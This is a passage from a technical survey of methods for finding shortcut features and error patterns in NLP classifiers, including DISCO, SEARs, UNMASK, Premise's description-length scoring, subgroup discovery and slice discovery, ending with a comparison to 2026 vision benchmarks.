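Splicing often produces nonsense. One of the texts in the experiment reads "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". The training data contains few sentences like this, so the model's reaction may be weak evidence of how it treats the phrase in normal reviews.

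*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that edited texts stay within the range of texts the model was trained on. Its editing program changes a known shortcut and keeps the rest of the content the same. DISCO's splices often produce texts outside the training range.

Much smaller changes can affect a model's judgments. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds spelling and punctuation errors to texts and has four language models judge them for bias. The edits never add, remove or reorder content words, yet the paper warns that such noise can make bias appear where there is none.

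Inserting patterns more carefully would help. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a program inserts an adverb or adjective where it fits grammatically in a prompt. It makes several versions, has a language model rate how natural they are, and keeps the most natural one. Inserting a fragment such as "in its", which DISCO linked to positive predictions on SST-2, is harder because the words around it have to change too.

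### Contexts on which the model is undecided

Neutral contexts also make an effect easier to find. In the crude classifier, a context that scores zero is neutral, and adding "fun" to it always produces a positive prediction. But adding "fun" to the ten film reviews changes none of the predictions, because the four negative reviews all score −2 or less and "fun" raises a score by only 1.

The same is true of probabilities. Raising a prediction from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 2.3. A phrase that had this effect on the odds everywhere would barely pass DISCO's test, but it would raise a prediction of 5% to only 11%. Most people wouldn't call such a phrase a shortcut that decides the model's answer.

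Zhang and colleagues chose neutral contexts so that other strong phrases wouldn't hide the effect of the one being tested. This is reasonable, though they acknowledge that it narrows the range of contexts and may make them unlike the training data. The average in the formula no longer runs over contexts in general, so a rule shows only that a phrase can change the prediction when the context is neutral. To find out how often the phrase affects predictions on real text, a developer could also insert it into randomly chosen texts and count how many predictions change.

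### Agreement with LIME and ExPred

Zhang and colleagues checked DISCO's rules against LIME and ExPred, two methods that explain single predictions. ExPred is a classifier that selects words from the text and bases its prediction on them. For each text that matched a rule, they ranked the words by importance and checked whether the rule's words were near the top. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The table compares the 15 patterns with the widest coverage before and after the causality check.

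| Dataset | LIME, before | LIME, after | ExPred, before | ExPred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| SST-2 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

These scores are high, but the causality check changed them by less than 0.05, and on Movies the agreement with LIME fell slightly. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the check removes patterns that have no influence.

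The score is also lenient. In an example from the paper, a text consists of the words a, b and c, with importance scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the rule contains a and b. Only one of the rule's words, b, is among the two most important words in the text, yet the agreement is 0.89. The formula weights each rule word missing from the top two by its importance, so including a word with low LIME importance lowers the score only slightly.

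### Good and bad reasons

DISCO doesn't test whether a rule is a good reason for a prediction. If "the best movie" causes a positive prediction, most people would accept it as a good reason. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked four machine learning developers to mark the rules that were "wrong reasons", meaning incomprehensible or implausible for the task.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The developers agreed completely on MultiRC, where some patterns were little more than punctuation. On CLIMATE-FEVER, kappa was at least 0.54 for BERT and a variant called SBERT. For an LSTM on SST-2, it was −0.041, slightly worse than chance, mainly because the rules were very short. For example, one rule linked "n't" to negative predictions. Negation is more common in complaints, but it can also reverse a complaint,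 so either answer is defensible.

Some rules are easier to reject. The phrase "this film" led to negative predictions from BERT on Movies and positive predictions from SBERT on SST-2, and it can hardly be a good reason for both.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automatically classify single words as genuine or spurious. They call a word genuine if people would expect it, all else being equal, to help determine the label, and spurious otherwise. For film reviews, "wonderful" is genuine and "Spielberg" is spurious, even if his films usually get good reviews.

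Their program removes the word from a sentence and looks for the most similar context with a different word in its place. It then compares the two gold labels, with positive counted as 1 and negative as −1:

τ(w) = average over sentences s containing w of ( label of s − label of its match )

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its match, with "rare" instead of "refreshing", came from a negative one. Their labels differ by 2, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine. A sentence about Spielberg's direction matched one about Kevin's, and both were positive, so the difference is 0. This method uses existing texts to approximate an intervention, but it compares gold labels, so it doesn't test the model.

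Good matches are often missing, so Wang and Culotta fed τ and several measures of match quality into a second classifier, which learned from words that people had labeled spurious or genuine. Given one word of each kind, it correctly identified the spurious one 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. That is well above the 50% expected by chance but not good enough to replace a person. The human annotators agreed on 96% of the words.

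Removing the spurious words from a review classifier improved its predictions on sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label and worsened them where the words pointed to the right one. The second group was larger, so overall performance fell. A developer would accept that only if the correlations between the words and the labels were likely to change in new data.

### Swapping synonyms

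Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, combined this distinction with tests on the model itself. They used attention to list important words, then looked for words that mattered in one dataset but not in another. For example, "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews, while "good" should matter in restaurant reviews too. But "delicious" rarely appears in film reviews, so this comparison alone would flag it even though it is a valid basis for judging a restaurant review.

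The program therefore replaced each suspected word with synonyms and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. If the model responds to a word's meaning, its accuracy should stay about the same. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a kitchen product changed the prediction from negative to positive. The table shows what share of the top 50 words people judged spurious after each step.

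| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The swaps clearly helped on the first two datasets, although two thirds of the final SST-2 list were still not spurious. Swaps can also mislead, because the new word may differ in meaning or be harder for the model. One published example replaces "iPhone" with "ipod", a different product, and a model may mishandle a rare synonym even if it handles the original word correctly. The ratings don't show whether the swaps misled, because people judged whether the word determined the sentiment, not whether the model relied on it.

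### Rules that change the wording and keep the meaning

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents SEARs, a method that searches for replacements such as "movie" → "film" that keep a text's meaning but make correct predictions wrong.

The program paraphrases sentences by translating them into other languages and back. It scores each paraphrase by its probability divided by the probability of getting the original sentence back, and discards those with low scores. If a paraphrase changes the prediction, the program turns the difference into candidate rules, some with parts of speech in place of words. For example, "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" yield the rules "What" → "Which" and "What" + noun → "Which" + noun. The first rule fails because it would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program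 keeps only rules for which at least 90% of the rewrites preserve the meaning. From these, it picks a small set that changes as many different predictions as possible.

| Rule | Task | Correct predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| color → colour | questions about images | 2.2% |
| What + noun → Which + noun | questions about images | 3.9% |
| ? → ?? | questions about a text | 3% |
| movie → film | film review sentiment | 2% |
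| film → movie | film review sentiment | 1% |
| is → was | film review sentiment | 4% |

In the published examples, replacing "movie" with "film" turns some negative predictions positive, and the reverse replacement turns some positive predictions negative. The model apparently treats "film" as more favorable. Each rule changes few predictions, probably those already close to the decision boundary.

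Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people trained in machine learning or language processing to write such rules. Their rules made about 3% of correct predictions wrong on each of two tasks, answering questions about images and classifying sentiment. When the same people instead reviewed 20 SEARs per task and kept up to ten that they accepted, those rules made 14.2% wrong for image questions and 10.9% for sentiment. Reviewing also took less time than writing. But people accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 rules for image questions, compared with 17.3 for sentiment. The rejected rules included "on" → "in", which changes the meaning of a question about where something is.

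Retraining on rewritten examples reduced these failures from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and to 3.4% for sentiment, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The researchers tested the new models with the same rules they had used for retraining, so this doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to other rewordings.

SEARs and DISCO find different problems. SEARs can replace "color" with "colour", but "because he's" has no obvious paraphrase. DISCO would not test "colour" if the training data contained only the American spelling.

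### Removing a pattern with a language model

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to edit texts more naturally. One model reads unlabeled examples and proposes patterns as short Python expressions, such as one that tests whether two sentences share more than half of their words. Fisher's test, repeated on held-out texts, selects the patterns associated with a gold label. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the result. The pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by a large enough amount and consistently enough.

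On MultiNLI, the search started with 625 candidate patterns and selected 10 for testing. The tests confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The table shows four of these patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
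| negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| "there" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

The third pattern shows why a developer has to test each model separately, since both classifiers learned from the same data. A strong association with a label doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last pattern, but that pattern is a doubtful example. Its average drop was nearly as large as the one for negation, which passed. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, or roughly 17 in the sample of 5,000 texts, so the test may have had too little data.

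For film review sentiment, the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested, although they included words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The average change was below one percentage point. The model may still use these words. If an editor removes "terrible" and keeps the review just as negative, the new text has to express the criticism in some other way, and the model can react to that. DISCO would probably find that "terrible" causes negative predictions, because it tests whether inserting the word can change the prediction. Both results would be right, since replacing a word with an equivalent tests only whether the exact wording matters.

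This distinction is harder to maintain for toxic comments. All ten patterns passed, and removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, about 67 points for BERT. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, and removing it may make the comment less toxic, so part of the drop may be correct. The editor also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the drop is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. In a separate check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the gold label.

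*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) changes the correct answer instead. It finds bigrams such as "nobody is" that are associated with contradiction, then has a language model edit the premise so that the label changes. The edited pairs serve as training data, but they would also make a good test, because a model that relied on "nobody is" would still predict contradiction after the edit.

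### Tests on language models that judge texts

Similar tests now cover language models that score other models' answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a scoring bias as a systematic difference between the scores of two inputs that differ only in surface features. A language model creates these pairs by adding a few transitional phrases, some scholarly terms or an academic-style citation to an answer. The citation is a debatable choice because a real one can be a good reason to trust an answer. Whether the judge is biased therefore depends partly on whether it could have detected that the source was irrelevant or invented.

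*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests misinformation detectors by having language models rewrite texts with a different tone or choice of words. It uses a sentiment classifier to confirm that the tone changed. These tests cover broad features of style chosen in advance, so they won't discover an unexpected phrase the way DISCO can.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to a search. It studies reward models, which score answers when language models are trained. From 50 pairs of answers, it generated possible explanations for one reward model's preferences, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and grouped the rest into six potential biases. Fine-tuning on data that targeted these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability. Fifty pairs are enough to find common biases, but a phrase that occurs in 1% of pairs would be missing from about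 60% of such samples.

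## Finding the word combinations that mark a model's errors

Inserting or deleting a pattern shows whether it changes a model's predictions, but not whether those predictions are wrong. To find error patterns, a developer runs the model on texts with gold labels and relabels each text "right" or "wrong" depending on whether the prediction matches. The miner then looks for patterns that are more common in the wrong texts. None of the texts should come from the training data. Deep learning models often fit that data almost perfectly, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that their mistakes on it reveal little about how they handle new inputs.

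Relabeling only works if an answer is clearly right or wrong. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that correctness is much less clear for generated text, and it compares two models instead.

Premise, the method by Hedderich and colleagues, scores whole sets of patterns, so a pattern has to add something that the others don't already cover. If patterns were scored separately, the list of the best ones for a model that can't count would fill up with overlapping patterns like "many", "how many" and "how many are".

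A Premise pattern is a list of word groups, such as (how)(many) or (what)(color | colors | colour), and a text matches if it contains exactly one word from each group. The order of the words doesn't matter, and a pattern can't require a word to be absent.

### Choosing patterns by description length

Premise chooses among sets of patterns using the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2020) gives the example of a text that repeats "baobab" a thousand times. A one-line program can print this text, while a random string of the same letters and length has no description much shorter than itself.

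For pattern mining, the description has two parts:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the patterns, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data using them. Adding patterns usually increases L(M) and reduces L(D | M). The program calculates how long each description would be and compares the results, without actually compressing anything.

The principle can also be explained without compression. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) treats it as an extension of statistical methods that reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity. However, the size of the penalty depends on the code, which researchers design themselves. Galbrun warns that this can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale".

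Premise describes which words occur in which texts. It assumes an imagined receiver who already knows which texts the model got wrong, so a pattern is useful if this knowledge shortens the description of where its words occur.

### The score for one word

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and one word occurs in 100 of the questions. There are C(1000, 100) ways to choose 100 questions out of 1,000, so stating which ones contain the word takes log₂ C(1000, 100), or 464.4 bits. Premise can also describe the wrong and right answers separately. If k of the 100 questions are errors, this takes

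log₂ C(200, k) + log₂ C(800, 100 − k)

bits. The table gives the result for four values of k. If the word had nothing to do with errors, we would expect k to be about 20.

| Errors among the 100 questions | One description (bits) | Separate descriptions (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 464.4 | 461.2 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 464.4 | 456.4 | 8.0 |
| 45 | 464.4 | 434.8 | 29.6 |
| 60 | 464.4 | 397.4 | 67.0 |

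Stating a one-word pattern takes about 27 bits with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. About ten of these identify the word, and about nine allow different frequencies for right and wrong answers. The rest cover details such as the number of patterns and groups. With 60 errors, the pattern shortens the total description by about 40 bits, so by this criterion Premise would add it. With 20 errors, it would make the description about 24 bits longer. The pattern starts to shorten the description at about 45 errors, slightly more than twice the expected number.

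Patterns with several words work the same way, except that one description covers all the words. If "how" and "many" both occur in a question, Premise records once that the pattern matches, then describes any remaining occurrences of each word separately. This also lets Premise avoid redundant patterns. Once (how)(many) is in the set, adding (many)(are) shortens the description less, because the first pattern already accounts for most occurrences of "many".

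A group of alternatives takes extra bits to describe, because the description has to specify which word each matching text contains. If 50 wrongly answered questions match (what)(color | colour), 40 with "color" and 10 with "colour", specifying the word in each question takes log₂ C(50, 10), or about 33 bits.

### Fisher's exact test

Premise also requires every pattern to pass Fisher's exact test, which asks how likely such a concentration of errors would be by chance. With N texts, E errors and a pattern that matches s texts, k of them errors, the p-value is

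p = Σ from j = k to min(s, E) of C(E, j) × C(N − E, s − j) / C(N, s)

Each term is the probability that exactly j of the s texts would be errors if the pattern were unrelated to them. Premise requires p to be below 0.01. In the example, 30 errors are enough to pass.

For single words, the test and the score are closely related, because the saving in the table is −log₂ of the first term in the sum. A saving of 67 bits therefore means that chance would produce exactly 60 errors about once in 10²⁰ tries. The ten film reviews provide far too little evidence. Both reviews that contain "not" are errors, but this has a 1 in 15 probability of happening by chance and saves only 3.9 bits, so Premise would reject the pattern on both the test and the score.

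Fisher's test seems redundant for single words, since a word needs about 45 errors to meet the score's requirement but only 30 to pass the test. The test matters more for combinations, which can also score well because their words occur together. Suppose "fire" and "hydrant" occur in the same 100 questions, and the model gets 20 of them wrong. Describing the words separately takes 929 bits. Describing them as a pattern takes 461 bits, plus about 44 to state the pattern, which saves more than 420 bits even though the pattern reveals nothing about errors. Fisher's test correctly rejects it, with a p-value above 0.5.

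Even with the test, a list sorted by bits saved can put fixed phrases weakly linked to errors above words strongly linked to them. With 30 errors instead of 20, "fire hydrant" would pass and save almost 430 bits, over ten times as much as the single word with 60 errors. Developers should probably also look at each pattern's error rate.

Hedderich and colleagues don't correct the 0.01 threshold for the number of patterns tested, because a pattern that passes must also reduce the description length. This argument is good for single words but weaker for fixed phrases, which easily meet that second requirement. Among 1,000 fixed phrases unrelated to errors, up to ten could pass the test by chance.

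### The search

There are far too many possible sets of patterns to try them all, and the score doesn't have a property like Apriori's that would let a program safely skip most of them. Premise therefore builds one set step by step. It starts with no patterns, describing each word on its own, and in each round considers four kinds of change:

- describing a single word separately for right and wrong answers
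- combining two words into a new pattern
- adding a word to an existing pattern
- merging two existing patterns

It calculates the new description length and p-value for every candidate, then makes the change that saves the most bits among those that pass the test. If this change extends or merges patterns, the new pattern replaces the old ones. The search ends when no change shortens the description.

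The search is greedy, so it can miss the best set. It also skips pairs of words whose texts overlap by less than 0.3, since such pairs rarely save much. For example, suppose "not" and "great" each occur in 100 of 1,000 reviews but only ten reviews contain both, and the model gets all ten wrong. Describing the pair as a pattern would take about 44 bits and save only about 11, so skipping it does no harm. With ten times as many reviews of every kind, however, the pattern would take about 47 bits and save about 82. Adding it would then improve the score, but the overlap would be as low as before, so Premise would still skip the pair, even though words like "not" and "great" matter mainly in combination.

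### Alternatives from word embeddings

Combining words into groups of alternatives would enlarge the search enormously, so Premise only tries grouping words with similar meanings. It finds these words using FastText embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar numbers to words used in similar ways. Researchers trained the embeddings on large collections of web pages and Wikipedia articles. Because the embeddings don't come from the model under study, Premise needs no access to that model's inner workings.

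For each word, the program looks up the five nearest neighbors and tries grouping the word with the nearest one, then with the nearest two, and so on. In a set of questions about images, for example, the neighbors of "photo" include "photograph" and "pic", and those of "say" include "think" and "want". The neighbors of "color" include "colour", but also "purple" and "gray".

Premise drops a group if its words occur together too often or if their embeddings aren't close enough. But close embeddings only show that words are related. "Photo" and "photograph" are interchangeable in most questions, while "What does the sign say?" and "What does the man want?" call for quite different kinds of answers. The model may therefore fail on the words in a group for different reasons.

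### Rare errors and large vocabularies

Error patterns are harder to find in better models. Suppose a model gets only 100 of 10,000 questions wrong, and a word occurs in 100 questions, three of them errors. That is three times the average error rate, but chance alone would produce at least three errors about 8% of the time. Separate descriptions would save only about 4 bits. The word would need about 12 errors, or 12 times the average rate, to save more bits than it adds. In the earlier example, a little over twice the average was enough. A developer can get more errors by testing the model on more texts, but the gold labels cost money.

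A large vocabulary causes a different problem because it allows so many word combinations. For example, 23,000 distinct words form about 264 million pairs, before counting any alternatives. Hedderich and colleagues report that Premise finished within four hours on an ordinary computer for a corpus with a vocabulary of this size and 16,000 sentences. Two sets of questions about images, with vocabularies of 2,429 and 5,351 words, took less than 20 minutes each. The researchers leave vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words to future work.

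Many older methods struggle at much smaller sizes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, a short summary of the work, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) write that they compared Premise with more than ten other methods and that some didn't finish a single run within 12 hours.

### Subgroup discovery

Subgroup discovery, an older field of data mining, looks for easily described parts of a dataset in which some outcome is unusually common. The usual approach is to score each subgroup by its size and how far its outcome rate deviates from the average, then return the k best. One simple score is the number of errors in the subgroup minus the number expected at the average error rate.

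This kind of ranking can easily list the same weakness several times. Suppose that in the 1,000 questions with 200 errors, "many" occurs in 100 questions with 60 errors, so it scores 40. If {how, many} occurs in 98 questions with the same 60 errors, it scores 40.4, and {how, many, are}, in 80 questions with 50 errors, scores 34. An unrelated weakness, {what, color}, in 90 questions with 45 errors, scores 27. The three highest-scoring subgroups are then all about counting, so a developer who asks for three does not see the weakness on color questions.

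Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *Robust subgroup discovery*, address both this redundancy and the tendency of top subgroups not to hold up on new data. They use description length to build an ordered list of subgroups. Each text counts only toward the first subgroup it matches, so a near-copy of an earlier subgroup has few texts left to describe. The score for adding a subgroup works like a statistical test with a penalty for the number of possibilities tried.

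The drawback is that readers can't interpret a later entry without the earlier ones. In the researchers' list for a dataset of animals, according to the fifth subgroup, 100% of animals without feathers are mammals. Fish and frogs also lack feathers, but earlier subgroups already removed them. Premise's patterns can overlap, so a developer can check each one separately.

### Rule lists

*Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019) presents CLASSY, whose rule lists have the same order dependence. CLASSY also minimizes description length, but it uses the words to predict the label, here "right" or "wrong", whereas Premise uses the label to describe the words. Its objective therefore doesn't reward finding that "fire" and "hydrant" occur together. Once a single word predicts errors reasonably well, CLASSY may gain little from adding a second,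 even if it would help a reader understand the problem.

This may partly explain why its rules on real data are short. The table shows how many patterns each method returned for the errors and correct answers of Visual7W and LXMERT, two models that answer questions about images. Average pattern lengths, in words, are in parentheses.

| Method | How it chooses patterns | Visual7W | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
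| Premise | shortest description of the words | 55 (3.4) | 75 (2.7) |
| CLASSY | shortest description of the labels | 19 (1.3) | 36 (1.3) |
| Subgroup discovery | top 100 by score | 100 (2.3) | 100 (2.5) |
| Cortana, a subgroup discovery tool | score, with at least 1% of texts covered | 15 (2.3) | 2 (3.0) |
| SPuManTE | statistical significance | 575 (2.9) | 951 (3.9) |
| Decision tree | best separation of right from wrong | 4,309 (3.6) | 3,371 (2.7) |
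| RIPPER | accurate if-then rules | 0 | 3 (3.0) |

A short list of patterns isn't necessarily a good one. RIPPER, the rule learner that Sushil and colleagues used to imitate a network, found no patterns for Visual7W. Cortana requires a pattern to match at least 1% of the 28,032 Visual7W questions, or about 280, so it misses any rarer weakness. Hedderich and colleagues requested 100 subgroups from it, and they write that often ten or more of these described the same problem.

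### Significant pattern mining

SPuManTE is one of the methods that return every pattern with a statistically significant link to a label. These methods may test billions of patterns, so they need a strict correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it treats "how many" and "how many are" as unrelated tests, even though the two patterns match mostly the same texts.

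Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, account for this overlap by randomly shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels among the texts 1,000 to 10,000 times. After each shuffle, their program records the smallest p-value that any pattern reaches by chance. To limit the chance of even one false discovery to 5%, it sets the significance threshold so that no more than 5% of these smallest p-values fall at or below it.

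The program can speed this up by skipping patterns that are too rare to be significant even if every match is an error. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a pattern that occurs in three questions has a p-value of at least 0.008. At a significance threshold of 10⁻⁸, the program can skip any pattern that occurs in fewer than 12 questions.

Newer methods are much faster but still return long lists of patterns. In the tests in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024), the new method finished the hardest datasets in five days, while an older one would have needed about a year and a half. On the six largest or most complex datasets, the new method returned either the maximum number of patterns allowed or more than 600. Such methods are meant to return every significant pattern, so long lists are expected, but a developer who wants to know what is wrong with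 a model still has to sort through many variations of the same pattern.

### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which searches a table for slices, or subsets of the data such as customers from one country, where a model performs poorly. It compares the model's average loss on each slice with its average loss on the remaining data. Loss measures error but also reflects confidence, so a confidently wrong answer counts more than a narrowly wrong one. Premise does not take confidence into account.

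A slice must pass a significance test (Welch's t-test) and also have a large enough effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the losses in the two parts. If we use a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the word with 60 errors in 100 questions has an effect size of about 1.03, which counts as large. With 20 errors, it would be zero.

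The search starts with single conditions and adds more to a slice only if it isn't already problematic. This keeps the results simple and avoids some redundancy, but on text it can stop too early. If "many" qualifies by itself, the program reports it and never tries "how many", which might describe the problem better.

Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder on tables with 15 and 29 features. Text is much harder because every word in the vocabulary is a feature, so a vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million pairs to check. Slice Finder was one of the methods that didn't finish within 12 hours on Hedderich and colleagues' data.

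### Slices from embeddings

Other methods avoid searching the enormous number of word combinations by grouping similar texts. An embedding represents each text as a point, so a program can look for clusters of points with many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) did this for images and medical recordings. It found 36% of 1,235 known slices, or groups with many errors, which was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

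*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to text with a method called Edisa. It groups texts by their embedding, the model's prediction, and the difference between the prediction and the gold label. Using several signals helps because clustering by meaning alone ignores the model's behavior, while clustering by predictions alone mixes unrelated texts (*AIA²*, 2026). Edisa keeps the clusters with low accuracy, then checks which of 38 linguistic features are unusually common in each one.

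Premise can't detect some of these features because it records only whether a word is present. For example, a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical wrongly accepted "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", which has one "on" too many. The correct version, "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies", contains the same set of words, so Premise can't distinguish the two. N-grams or DESQ's sequences would preserve the order, but they would make the list of candidates grow again.

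The number of clusters usually has to be set in advance or chosen by a separate criterion. For a comparison with three earlier methods, *CB-SLICE* (2026) tried between 2 and 20 clusters and chose the number using a measure of how well separated they were. Clusters also have no names, and the names people give them can be misleading. In the user study *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different people formed different hypotheses about the same group of images. Even when a description fit most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do poorly on all the images that matched it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that a model often doesn't underperform on the whole concept that a discovered slice seems to represent.

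Premise's patterns are easier to check, since anyone can find all the texts that match (how)(many) and count the errors. But the pattern alone doesn't show that the model can't count. To test that, a developer would also need counting questions with other wording, such as "What number of birds can you see?"

### Errors without a common word

A model may also fail on texts that share a meaning but no particular words, such as sarcastic reviews. A list of word combinations would probably miss most of these.

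Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence of how much shared wording helps. To find groups of online comments with as little human labeling as possible, they trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of Llama 3.1, a language model, and repeatedly added a label for the comment whose classification was least certain. The classifier learned to recognize comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but it hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels on comments that readers had marked as sad or disagreed with. The researchers attribute the difference to shared vocabulary, though the categories also differ in other ways, such as how much people agree on them. A search for words is unlikely to do better on these harder groups than a classifier that uses a language model's representations.

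Some errors occur because a word is missing. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by the chest drains used to treat them, and that therefore often fail on patients without a drain. Similarly, a text model might recognize complaints only by the word "refund" and miss the others. Premise can't represent the absence of "refund" as an error pattern. It might still find "refund" as a pattern of correct answers, since it searches for patterns of both, but the developer would have to infer that the model misses complaints without the word.

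### What causes the errors

Even a pattern with a very high error rate doesn't explain why the model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common reasons for poor performance on a slice: the model saw few such examples in training, it relies on a feature that happened to be correlated with the label, or the labels themselves are unreliable. For example, if the model gets most "how many" questions wrong, it may have seen too few of them, or it may always answer "two" because that was the most common number in training. It may even be counting correctly while the people who wrote the gold labels miscounted.

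The words may not be causing the errors. If people mostly ask "how many" about crowded pictures, the model may fail because the pictures are crowded and do just as badly on any other question about them. A developer could test this by asking other questions about the same pictures and "how many" questions about simpler ones. The result would help in choosing a fix, since more counting questions in the training data might help a model that can't count but would do little for one that can't make out small objects.

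## What error patterns revealed and whether acting on them helped

Hedderich and colleagues used Premise to study the errors of three models. Visual7W and LXMERT answer questions about images, and the third model finds names in text. All three are old, so the results show what mining can reveal about a model but provide little evidence about current ones.

### Questions about images

Visual7W picks one of four answers and got 54% of questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. LXMERT, a newer model with a different task, scored 70%. Premise found 29 patterns of errors and 26 of correct answers for Visual7W, and 41 patterns of errors and 34 of correct answers for LXMERT.

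Many of the error patterns suggest a specific weakness. Both models had trouble with (how)(many), as in "how many elephants are there". Visual7W also failed on color questions and on questions about position, with patterns such as (left)(to) and (on)(top)(of). Its pattern for questions like "what does the sign say" points to trouble with reading. LXMERT seems to have had the same trouble, since its patterns include "letter" and (name)(of), as in the name of a restaurant.

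Another Visual7W pattern was the single token "UNK", which replaces any word outside the model's vocabulary. Nobody could answer "how are the UNK covered" without knowing the missing word. A larger vocabulary might help here, but better vision wouldn't.

Premise found no color or position patterns for LXMERT, and Hedderich and colleagues suggest that the newer model handles such questions better. That is plausible, but an error pattern only shows that a model does worse on some questions than on the rest. If LXMERT got 30% of color questions wrong, about the same as its overall error rate, Premise would find no pattern. The two models also answered different sets of questions, and one set may have had easier color questions.

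Some patterns in the model's correct answers revealed flaws in the data. Premise found one in questions about who took a photo, which the model could answer with "photographer" every time. It also found the pattern (clock)(time), in questions whose gold label was usually "UNK" because the vocabulary didn't include the actual times. The model therefore got credit for answering "UNK" without having to read the clock, a flaw that would not have shown up in an analysis of its errors alone.

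The researchers also added the correct answer to the words of each question. This split the "when" questions into two groups. The model did well when the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime" and badly when it was "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime". This makes sense, because a picture usually shows whether it is light outside but not whether it is 10 a.m. or 3 p.m. Patterns like these help explain past errors, but they can't flag a new question as risky, because its answer isn't known.

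### The same weaknesses in 2026

Current models are far better at such questions, though not fully reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One prompt required counting the mugs in the foreground that had no steam coming from them, and another required naming the colors of certain letters in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a prompt. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

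*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used harder pictures. It included only questions that three people had all answered correctly and that were not too easy for models. The table compares the old error patterns with the best score among the eight models tested. A model gets credit for a question if at least one of its three tries is right.

| Skill | Visual7W error pattern | LXMERT error pattern | Best score in 2026, on hard questions |
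|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | (how)(many) | (how)(many) | 27.5% |
| Color | (what)(color, colors or colour) | none | 69.2% |
| Position | (left)(to) | none | 56.5% (relative orientation) |
| Reading | (what)(does)(say or a related word) | (name)(of) | 45.3% (text content) |

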